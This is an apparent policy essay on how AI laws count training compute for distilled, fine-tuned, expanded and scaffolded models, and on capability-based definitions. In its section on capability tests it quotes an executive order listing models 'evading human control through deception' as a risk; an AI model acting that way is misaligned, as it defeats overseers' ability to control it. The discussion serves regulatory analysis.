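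| Rule | Threshold | Student's training only (6 × 10^24) | Plus the teacher's writing (8 × 10^24) | Plus the teacher's training (3.1 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53; New York and Illinois from 2027 | 10^26 | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| EU AI Act, presumption of high-impact capabilities | 10^25 | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| European Commission guidelines, general-purpose model | 10^23 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

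Under the state laws and the EU presumption, the student's status changes only when the count includes the teacher's training. Adding the compute the teacher used to write text makes no difference here, but it could for a student nearer a threshold. If the teacher had written two and a half times as much text, the writing would have taken 5 × 10^24 FLOP and raised the student's total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the European threshold. Microsoft's phi-4 relied heavily on machine-written text. Producing that text, partly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute, though the Epoch AI essay treats phi-4 as a relatively extreme example.

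Of these laws, the AI Act is the clearest about counting the compute a teacher model uses to generate training data for a student. Article 51 refers to "cumulative" compute, and Recital 111 expressly includes synthetic data generation, so the example student's total under the Act is most naturally 8 × 10^24. Neither passage mentions the compute used to train the teacher, and Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the Act does not address model reuse. The Commission could still designate the student as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities.

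SB 53 is vaguer. Its rule on later training covers changes to "a preceding foundation model". Distillation trains a separate network, the student, and does not modify the teacher, so the computing power used to train the teacher probably doesn't count toward the student's total. It is less clear whether the computing power used to generate the teacher's text counts. SB 53 counts computing power used to train the model, and a regulator could argue that this includes producing the training text, since the list of what the count "shall include" does not have to be complete. A developer could reply that the legislature named fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, which the AI Act had named a year earlier.

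Pistillo and Villalobos also consider a developer that trains a very large teacher, never releases it, and sells only the student. SB 53 would still cover the company, because training the teacher is enough to make it a frontier developer. If the company is large, its published safety framework must also address risks from using the teacher internally. But the student would not be a frontier model, so the company would not have to publish a transparency report or report incidents for it.

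### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and bigger copies

Fine-tuning changes a model's own weights, so a regulator can add the compute it uses to the compute used for pre-training. For years this hardly mattered, because fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training and mostly adapted abilities the model already had.

Reinforcement learning has made later training much more important. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 training steps. According to the Epoch AI essay, the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. The model's general ability surely grew by less than its score, because the competition is a narrow measure that this kind of training targets directly. Even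 so, a compute count that stopped at pre-training would have missed most of what made R1-Zero useful for mathematics.

Lawmakers and researchers have set very different thresholds for later training. California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model would have counted only as a "derivative" of the original.

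Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for its most capable class, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise.

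Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They start from the Chinchilla experiments, in which a model's error in predicting text, L, fell slowly as compute, C, rose:

L ∝ C^(−0.15)

Random variation in the error was about 1%, so they look for a 2% improvement, which is too large to be chance. That improvement requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

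| Rule | When later training counts | Minimum for an original of 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53; New York and Illinois from 2027 | Always, added to the original run | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | From 3 × 10^25 FLOP and above $10 million, if the original was already covered | 3 × 10^25 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos (proposal) | Above 15% of the original compute | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| European Commission guidelines | Above a third of the original compute, for a modifier to become a provider | 10^26 |

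These rules serve different purposes. SB 53 and the 15% proposal determine whether a model's total compute passes a threshold, the Commission's one-third rule determines who is responsible for a modified model, and SB 1047's figure determined whether a modified model was legally a new one. R1-Zero's later training, for example, used about 20% of the original compute, which is enough to count under the 15% proposal. But if a separate company had done the same training on someone else's model, the Commission's one-third rule would not have made that company a provider.

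The 15% figure is based on pre-training, where each extra operation improves a model only slightly. The reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1-high probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original compute, so it would not count under the proposal. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. They want a minimum because a regulator could not sensibly track every modified model. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

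SB 1047 also had a gap that SB 53 closes. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then used another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, SB 1047 would not have counted the addition, because the original was not a covered model. SB 53 counts both, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP makes the result a frontier model.

SB 53 is less clear when a different company does the later training. Suppose a software firm spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a free model that was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The count includes the original run, so the modified model passes 10^26. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer, in wording identical to New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The firm has used almost none, so it probably isn't a frontier developer. The answer is less obvious for a company that adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP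 to someone else's 9 × 10^25. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

Model expansion is another way of building on an earlier run. A developer trains a small model, copies its weights into part of a larger network, and then trains the larger network, which learns faster because part of it already works. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute, depending on the method and the model. If a developer expands its own model, SB 53's "other material modifications" and the EU's "cumulative" count should both add the two runs together, but neither rule adjusts for the compute saved. A model that would have needed 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP from scratch might need only 7 × 10^25 by expansion, and so stay below the California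 threshold.

Two further methods come from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent, which can go on to surpass them. In one experiment, the new agent needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch. Reincarnation also reuses an earlier agent's learning. It reduced compute by a factor of 10 to 15 for equal performance, but only by a factor of two to five for better performance. Both results come from specialized agents, so they are weak evidence of how much compute a developer of general-purpose models could save.

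### How New York covered distilled models, then stopped

One 2025 New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, explicitly covered distillation. A model counted as a frontier model if it took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, or if its developer made it by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, regardless of what the distillation cost.

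The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that passed in June 2025 added a condition that the distilled model's own compute cost must exceed $5 million. Without a minimum, a large company would have needed a safety protocol for every small experiment that trained a model on a frontier model's answers. The legislators also narrowed "compute cost" to the cost of the final training run, which would exclude the compute the teacher model used to generate those answers.

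The example student would have narrowly qualified. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 10^26 FLOP costs around $100 million, so the student's 6 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $6 million and the teacher's 3 × 10^26 about $300 million. If computing prices fell by more than a sixth, the same student would cost less than the $5 million minimum.

The clause also defined distillation as supervised learning (training on examples of the desired output), which might not include reinforcement learning with the teacher as a grader. It required the student to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher but gave no test for similarity. The teacher had to qualify by its own compute and cost, so the clause did not cover a student trained by another student.

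The act's definition of a "large developer" limited the distillation clause most. The act's duties applied only to a large developer, one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models. An outside company that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have made a frontier model under the act but had no duties. It would have needed to make 17 such models to pass $100 million. The clause mainly extended the duties of companies that were already large to the smaller models they derived from their biggest ones.

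In December 2025, however, the journalist Issie Lapowsky reported in Transformer that legislators had included the clause so that a company like DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models this way, would still be subject to New York's rules. One of her anonymous sources said of the clause's removal, "They just let China off the hook." DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, which could have put V3 above the $5 million floor but by itself would have left the company far short of $100 million. The clause would not have covered DeepSeek unless the company had spent much more on other frontier models.

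Governor Kathy Hochul had until December 20 to sign or veto the bill. According to Lapowsky's sources, she proposed replacing the whole text with the language of SB 53, with minimal changes. In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, a procedure known as a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Hochul and Bores settled on a compromise of this kind. The compromise kept some of New York's own provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but dropped the bill's coverage of distilled models.

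Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025. Legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, it passed its second chamber on March 11, and she signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after her first signature, so the distillation clause may have been law, on paper, for eight days.

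In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), Hochul gave the general reason that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She could fairly have said this of the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities", but she does not single out distillation in the quoted text. The clause most likely disappeared because SB 53, the text she wanted to copy, had nothing like it. One of Lapowsky's sources suspected political pressure, because a campaign group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president had just begun advertising against Bores. The governor's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on her decisions.

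According to MultiState, both versions of the act cover the most advanced developers. That is largely true, but the amended act covers fewer of their models. A large company no longer has to publish anything about a distilled model below 10^26 FLOP. The original act also required developers to describe how they would test whether someone could use a frontier model "to create another frontier model" in a way that raised the risk of serious harm. Because distilled models counted as frontier models, this included testing whether someone could use a frontier model to make a dangerous distilled model. The amended act's list of topics for a safety framework includes no equivalent requirement.

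The distillation clause may reappear in Arizona. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, reports that a bill there, HB 4098, uses the same compute, cost and distillation criteria as the original RAISE Act.

### Why counting the teacher is hard

The simplest fix would be to add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. This would cover the example student under every law in the table above, but it would also cover many harmless models. If a company used the same teacher to train 50 models small enough to run on a phone, each with 10^21 FLOP of its own, every one would have a total of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and pass the threshold. The teacher's compute is a poor measure of what a small student can do, because a small network can learn only part of what a large one can do. New York's $5 million floor and its "similar or equivalent" test were both rough attempts to solve this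 problem.

A developer may also not know how much compute the teacher's training used, because the companies that sell access to the strongest models keep that figure secret. It isn't always clear which models were teachers, either. Much new text on the web comes from chatbots, so a model trained on web pages learns a little from many others, even if its developer didn't intend it. Counting is harder still if a student learns while its teacher is still in training, because a regulator has to decide how much of the teacher's run to count. Meta, for example, "codistilled" Llama 4 Maverick from a larger model called Behemoth.

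Some developers would conceal which model they distilled from. A company can use ordinary customer accounts to collect answers from a rival's model and train on them, in violation of the rival's terms. A rule that relies on the student model's developer to report the teacher model would then depend on that developer admitting misconduct. The teacher model's owner might notice an unusual volume of requests, but it cannot see what the customer did with the answers.

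Pistillo and Villalobos propose two rules for reused models. The first applies the law to a student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, which would cover the example student everywhere, along with the phone model. The second lowers the threshold for a reused model tenfold, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The example student, at 8 × 10^24, would then be above the European threshold and just below the American one.

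With the lower threshold, nobody needs to know the teacher's compute. But developers now train so many models partly on other models' text that the lower threshold would soon become the normal one. At the end of 2024, when fewer than 40 organizations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP, Pistillo and Villalobos thought this was manageable. They also warned that cheap reuse could increase the number of developers, and noted that a team of six had built Orca.

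An earlier draft of SB 1047 did not count the compute used to train teacher models. It covered any model with enough training compute to be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks. That wording would have kept up with efficiency gains and might also have covered strong distilled models, but the legislature replaced it with fixed numbers before passing the bill.

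### Rules for an honest count

A compute threshold needs rules about which compute counts. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, published guidelines in 2024 that count only end-to-end training and leave out versions of a model that the developer tried and abandoned. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that this approach would let developers move much of a project into exempt activities, and propose seven principles of their own.

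They start by counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, including for data preparation, discarded branches and training a teacher model. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek built the R1 it released on V3, so V3's teacher was presumably an earlier model of the R1 type, and telling which compute belongs to which model would require DeepSeek's own records.

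Developers could leave out of the count any compute that other people used to produce free, openly available models and data, since that compute is often impossible to trace and anyone can already use the results. Regulators could still count the compute behind anything the same developer had released in, say, the previous six months, so that a company can't exempt a half-finished model by publishing it. Developers could also leave out compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as testing a model for national security dangers, so that the law does not discourage this work.

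Under the other principles, developers may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but must submit an itemized report that an auditor can check. Cost and compute should each have a threshold, so that a developer who hides one may still exceed the threshold for the other. Regulators should revise the thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

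If the example student's developer also trained the teacher, these principles give a count of 3.1 × 10^26, above every threshold. If the developer paid another company for the teacher's answers, the principles seem to count only the compute behind those answers, for a total of 8 × 10^24. The total is the same if the developer runs a free teacher itself. The student could be identical, and equally dangerous, in all three cases, but SB 53 would cover only the developer that trained both models. Casper and colleagues accept a version of this result for open models, arguing that an open teacher's abilities are already available to everyone. That argument does not work for a paid teacher, because its owner can monitor and refuse customers, and the student's developer may not do so.

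A full count could also change the status of models now on the market. If any of the 2026 Claude models that Anthropic places below 10^26 FLOP was distilled from a larger Claude model, adding the larger model's training compute could put it above the threshold.

Casper and colleagues do not estimate what their rules would cost. Honest developers would have to log abandoned runs, estimate the compute used to generate answers they bought, and defend each safety exemption to an auditor. This is probably a small expense for a company that spends $100 million on a training run, but it is a heavier burden for a smaller developer that has to keep the same records just to prove it is below the threshold.

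With a wide count, developers would also lose some of the certainty that makes a compute threshold attractive. A company's legal position could change halfway through a project, when engineers decide to generate more synthetic data or throw away a failed run. Revising the threshold every few months would make planning even harder.

The Commission's rule for modifiers handles missing information more simply, by substituting a fixed figure when the modifier cannot know the original model's compute. A legislature could do the same for distillation by assigning a standard value to any teacher model whose compute is secret and letting the developer show that the true figure is lower. This would not catch a developer that trained on a rival model's answers and left them out of its report. An auditor might find the omission by comparing the student model's training data with the developer's purchases,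 but only if the law gave someone the power to inspect both.

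## What do definitions miss when ability comes from running a model longer or inside an agent?

Fine-tuning and distillation involve a training run that someone could measure. No training happens when a company runs a finished model for longer, connects it to tools, or runs fifty copies on one problem. The training total stays the same, so compute thresholds don't count whatever ability this adds. Most laws that use these thresholds also don't cover the company that added the ability, because they apply to whoever trained the model.

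### Ability without new weights

The simplest method is to let a language model reason longer by writing out intermediate steps before its answer. The model reads its own earlier text when it produces each new token, so it can split a hard problem into easier ones and correct its mistakes. Each extra token requires another pass through the network. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) call this method sequential scaling in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. In parallel scaling, the model attempts the same problem many times from scratch, and a person or a program picks one of the answers.

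The gain from repeated attempts follows from elementary probability. If a model solves a problem on a single try with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent tries. This helps only if a person or program can recognize the right answer. A computer can run 50 versions of a program against a set of tests, but few people could pick the one sound legal opinion out of 50.

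The formula applies to one problem at a time, so it can give the wrong result when used with an average across problems. Suppose a model has a 50% chance per try of solving each of two problems and no chance of solving eight others. Its average success rate is 10%, from which the formula predicts that it will solve 65% of the problems within ten tries. It would actually solve about 20%, and further tries would add almost nothing. Gains from repetition therefore tend to level off.

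Agent scaffolding, also called a harness, is ordinary software that runs a model in a loop. It gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model proposes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again to get the next step. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold may also save notes or replace old text with a summary, so a task can continue for much longer. Some scaffolds start more copies of the model, give each a part of the job and have one copy check the others' work.

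### What extra running time buys

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares models that each used 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP in training and had the same inference compute per token. A smaller model uses less compute per try, so it gets more tries. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters got 27 tries and found the right word 49.9% of the time. A model with 455 million parameters, sized by the usual Chinchilla ratio of training data to parameters, got two tries and found it 27.3% of the time.

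A compute threshold would treat these two models the same. But all the models in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. A problem also counted as solved if any try was right, which assumes that someone can identify the correct answer. Both models had the same training compute, so the experiment doesn't show how much training compute extra inference can replace.

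The usual estimate of how much inference compute can substitute for training compute comes from a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, uses it to suggest that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude from the same analysis that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, after which gains usually level off. In mathematics and coding the gains continue, and 100,000 to a million times more inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The analysis predates reasoning models, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still relies on it. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that the advantage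 of reasoning models on three benchmarks is equivalent to ten times more training compute. That figure probably combines the effect of running longer with the effect of training a model to reason.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has better evidence about large models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues kept each model fixed and raised the number of tokens it could use. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though they used only 12 problems. Going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by 11.9 points. Scores rose by less than 1.5 points on each of two software benchmarks and a medical one. The software benchmarks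 already had large token budgets, so their small gains don't mean that running time is unimportant for programming.

The institute's cybersecurity results matter most for laws such as SB 53, which count some cyberattacks as catastrophic risks. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models the institute tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. Newer models also tended to gain more from high token limits than older ones. A short test therefore understates what a model can do, and the gap may grow with each generation.

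### The same model in different scaffolds

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran the same models on the same tasks in four general-purpose scaffolds. They matched the tool permissions and resource limits, and ran every task four times. These are the average scores, out of 100, for one model, MiniMax M3:

| Scaffold | LOCA-Bench (long tasks with a lot to keep track of) | SWE-bench-45 (repairing software) |
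|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 87.0 | 30.6 |
| DeepAgents | 24.0 | 31.1 |
| OpenCode | 21.0 | 62.8 |
| Pi CLI | 12.7 | 52.2 |

The scaffold that worked best on the first benchmark worked worst on the second. In Codex CLI, MiniMax M3 even beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on LOCA-Bench, where GPT-5.5 scored 76.0.

Some of these gaps arise because a badly matched scaffold wastes a model's ability. Another model, Kimi K2.7, scored about 12 on a test of multi-day office work in two scaffolds and 70 in a third, even though it finished nearly every run normally in the first two. The cause makes little difference to a legislator, because a company that tests a model in a poor scaffold can honestly report a low score, while a customer with a better scaffold can get a far more capable product.

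Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder software test, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Claude Opus 4.6's score varied by 20 points or more between scaffolds. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, compares this to the difference between model generations. Scaffolds matter more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across scaffolds, and the agreement ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another.

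Small tests can also exaggerate the effect of changing the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a set of 15 tasks. Rerunning another model with identical settings moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks.

### What the threshold laws count

Ansari's September 2026 survey of ways to govern inference, *Beyond Training*, lists three training-compute regimes and marks each "silent" on inference. That is right about the thresholds but too strong as a description of everything in the laws, and the list leaves out the American state laws.

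| Instrument | Does the threshold count inference? | Other provisions that bear on how a model runs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only when a model generates training data | The Commission can consider a model's tools and autonomy when it designates one. A code of practice covers inference in assessments. |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | No | A separate definition covered models that someone could easily modify to do dangerous tasks |
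| UK code of practice (not statutory) | No | None listed |
| California SB 53; New York and Illinois from 2027 (missing from the survey) | No | Large developers must address risks from using their own models internally |

The AI Act comes closest to covering scaffolded models. Annex XIII lists what the Commission weighs when it designates a model as posing systemic risk, including the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. Ord adds that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements, requires them to account for inference compute. But this requirement applies to developers whose models the Act already covers, and it doesn't bring in a model below the threshold.

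SB 53's compute count includes "other material modifications" to an earlier model. Even if a scaffold counts as one, it would add almost nothing to the total, because writing a scaffold takes very little compute.

### Who develops an agent?

Suppose one company, the model maker, trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it. A second company, the agent maker, does no training but adds a web browser, a tool for running code, long-term memory and a controller that can start 100 copies of the model. It sells the result to offices as an assistant.

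The model is below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so neither company has duties under the law because of this product. If training the model had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the model maker would be a frontier developer, but the agent maker still would not, because it has trained nothing. That would be true even if SB 53's loose definition of a model included the whole agent.

The model maker's duties also fit the agent badly. The model maker would publish a transparency report about the model, perhaps before the agent existed. It would have to report serious incidents involving the model, but the agent maker would hold most of the records of what the agent did. If the model maker had released the weights for anyone to download, it might know nothing about the agent.

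California's vetoed SB 1047 would have partly addressed this. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that its definition of a "covered model derivative" included a copy of a covered model "combined with other software". The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't cause critical harm. But the clause applied only to copies of covered models, so it would not have included an agent built on the 4 × 10^25 model.

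### One agent under the AI Act

The AI Act assigns responsibility more completely by using separate terms for the parts of this product. The rented model is a general-purpose AI model, and its maker is the model's provider. At 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the model is over the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. Unless the maker rebuts that presumption, the maker must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These include risks from the model's use, so the maker must consider agents that other companies might build with it.

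The office assistant built around it is an AI system, so the Act's rules for systems apply as well. Under Article 3, anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name is a provider, so the agent maker is a provider too. This is the Act's main advantage over California's law, which gives the agent maker no legal role.

The agent maker has few duties here because most of the Act's obligations for systems depend on their use. A general office assistant isn't in a high-risk category, so the agent maker mainly has to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI. It doesn't have to test whether 100 copies with a code tool can do something that the model maker's tests didn't find.

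The agent maker doesn't become the provider of a new model either, because the Commission's one-third rule for modified models counts only training compute. Adding a scaffold uses none, however much it improves the product.

In the Act, a "substantial modification" is a change to a system already on the market that its provider didn't plan for in the original conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk rules or alter the system's intended purpose. The office assistant never had a conformity assessment, so adding memory or another 100 copies would not count. If the agent maker sold the same agent for sorting job applications, which is a high-risk use, an unplanned upgrade could count and trigger a new assessment. Whether an upgrade counts therefore depends on what the product is used for, and a general-purpose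 agent can become much more capable without being substantially modified in the legal sense.

If the model had taken only 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the presumption would also not apply. To designate the model anyway, the Commission would have to notice the agent and trace its abilities to a model that might look ordinary on its own. Ansari cites a related criticism by Kontosis, that the Act places obligations on model developers but leaves responsibility for harm after deployment largely unsettled.

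### Counting inference

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. They first estimate how much inference a model would normally need. Under Chinchilla scaling, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has roughly 9 × 10^10 parameters and needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token. They round this to 10^11 FLOP per token and would count anything far above it as extra training.

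In their example, the developer raises inference to 10^15 FLOP. They treat this as a thousandfold increase worth 100 times more training, which brings the model to the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP. The increase is actually 10,000-fold. At the rates Ord gives, that could be worth between 81 (3^4) and 10,000 times more training. The model would then count as anything from 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold, to 10^28, which is 100 times the threshold. Gains also level off at different points for different tasks, so a single conversion rate would be wrong for most of them.

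A law that counted inference would also have to count it per request, because the total grows with a model's popularity. A model with 10^12 parameters that answers a billion questions a day with 1,000 tokens each would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day and pass 10^26 in 50 days. But customers decide how long to run a model on a request, so the model's legal status could change after release because of something its developer never did and could not have predicted before training.

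Ord describes a simpler rule, which would keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one, such as 10^24, for models trained to use a lot of inference. This rule wouldn't need a conversion rate, but Ord objects that it blurs a clear line. A bigger problem is that most leading developers now make reasoning models, so the lower threshold would soon become the normal one, as it would for distilled models.

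A government could instead put duties on the companies that run models for customers. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for doing this, such as measuring tokens per request, checking customers' identity, limiting what tools an agent can use, and shutting down a running deployment. Fifteen are rated as having a commercial product, but the rating means only that the product exists, which is less than a regulator would need. The major providers already record token use for every request for billing. Ansari assigned the ratings, and a second rater who checked seven agreed exactly on five. Ansari rates no mechanism as adequate against a highly capable state that runs models itself, and the ratings don't cover people who run models on their own hardware. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than counting the compute in a training run.

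### Covering systems as well as models

A legislature could define a frontier system as a product built around a capable model and place separate duties on its maker. That definition would cover agent makers, but also thousands of small firms that connect a customer-service program to someone else's model. Training compute can't separate the risky products from the rest, since none of these firms trains anything. The law would need to test what the system can do or what people use it for. Testing capability would be expensive for a start-up that has never evaluated a model for dangerous abilities.

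Ansari summarizes a more cautious position from Williams and colleagues, who would begin with voluntary guidance for companies that build on others' models and stronger obligations on the original model maker. This would spare small firms, but it relies on the model maker to foresee scaffolds it may never see, which seems difficult given the scores for MiniMax M3. A narrower duty might work better. An agent maker could be required to tell the model maker which tools and permissions its product uses and how many copies of the model it runs, and to report serious accidents. Both requirements would be cheap to meet, and the model maker would learn what to test.

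### Testing again when the scaffold changes

SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model, and large developers must explain how they decide what is substantial. The statute leaves open whether a new scaffold counts as a substantial modification. A developer could reasonably argue that it doesn't, since the model is the same.

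Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops holding. Major changes, such as a new release, would trigger a review, and automated monitoring would run between reviews. They think an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they warn against judging a component in isolation.

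Major changes are hard to identify. A rule could list new tools, wider permissions or a tenfold increase in running time. But Zhang and colleagues held permissions and resource limits constant and still saw MiniMax M3 go from 12.7 to 87.0, so a change that looks minor can have a very large effect. A rule that covered every change would be very expensive to follow. With 71 hacking exercises, five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, the UK institute's protocol could use nearly 18 billion tokens on one model. A smaller test would be cheaper, but noise in its results could trigger an unnecessary review or hide a real improvement.

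More thorough initial testing would avoid some of this. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's performance across a range of inference budgets, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing in several scaffolds. A model maker that did both could publish the range of conditions it had tested, and only an agent maker that went well outside that range would need to test again. Most of the cost would fall on companies that already run such tests. The rule would still depend on the quality of the tests, which could miss an ability that an unforeseen scaffold brings out.

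## Do definitions based on capability last longer?

The wording of a capability-based definition usually stays accurate for longer than a compute threshold. A law that covers models able to help a novice make a biological weapon covers them whether the developer used 10^26 FLOP or a hundredth of that, and whether the ability came from pre-training, distillation or reinforcement learning. But capability is hard to measure, because somebody has to test each model, the tests become less useful over time, and people can disagree about what the wording covers. The EU's capability test has applied since August 2025, but in practice it still depends almost entirely on compute.

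### Three ways to write the test

A legislature can name dangerous tasks, compare a model with the best models of the day, or compare it with the models of a fixed year.

| Form | Source | A model is covered if it... |
|---|---|---|
| Named abilities | Executive Order 14110, broad definition (revoked) | performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health |
| Comparison with the best models | EU AI Act, Article 3(64) | matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models |
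| Comparison with the best models | Frontier Model Forum | outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months |
| Comparison with the best models | Brundage and colleagues | is no more than a year behind the state of the art |
| Comparison with a fixed year | California SB 1047, May 2024 text (replaced) | should perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024 |

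*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes in full the executive order's broad definition of a "dual-use foundation model". It covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, were trained on broad data, and worked in many contexts. They also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards meant to keep users from accessing these abilities.

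Because companies could always rely on the order's stopgap threshold of 10^26 FLOP, there is no record of how they or the courts would have interpreted the broad definition on its own.

The two twelve-month definitions differ in what they measure. The Frontier Model Forum accepts either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. In their January 2026 proposal for auditing AI companies, Brundage and colleagues use only a broad set of general benchmarks, but their definition covers systems as well as models, so an ordinary model in a strong scaffold could count.

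Developers could have applied SB 1047's clause before training a model, because it depended on expected performance. But if Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, they would have had to guess the scores of an unreleased 2024 model. The legislature later dropped the clause and added a minimum training cost.

### How the EU test works

The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk depend mainly on whether a model has high-impact capabilities. Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, calls for measuring these capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. The Commission is supposed to specify the tools in delegated acts, which amend or supplement parts of the Act without a new law. It had not done so when it issued its guidelines in July 2025.

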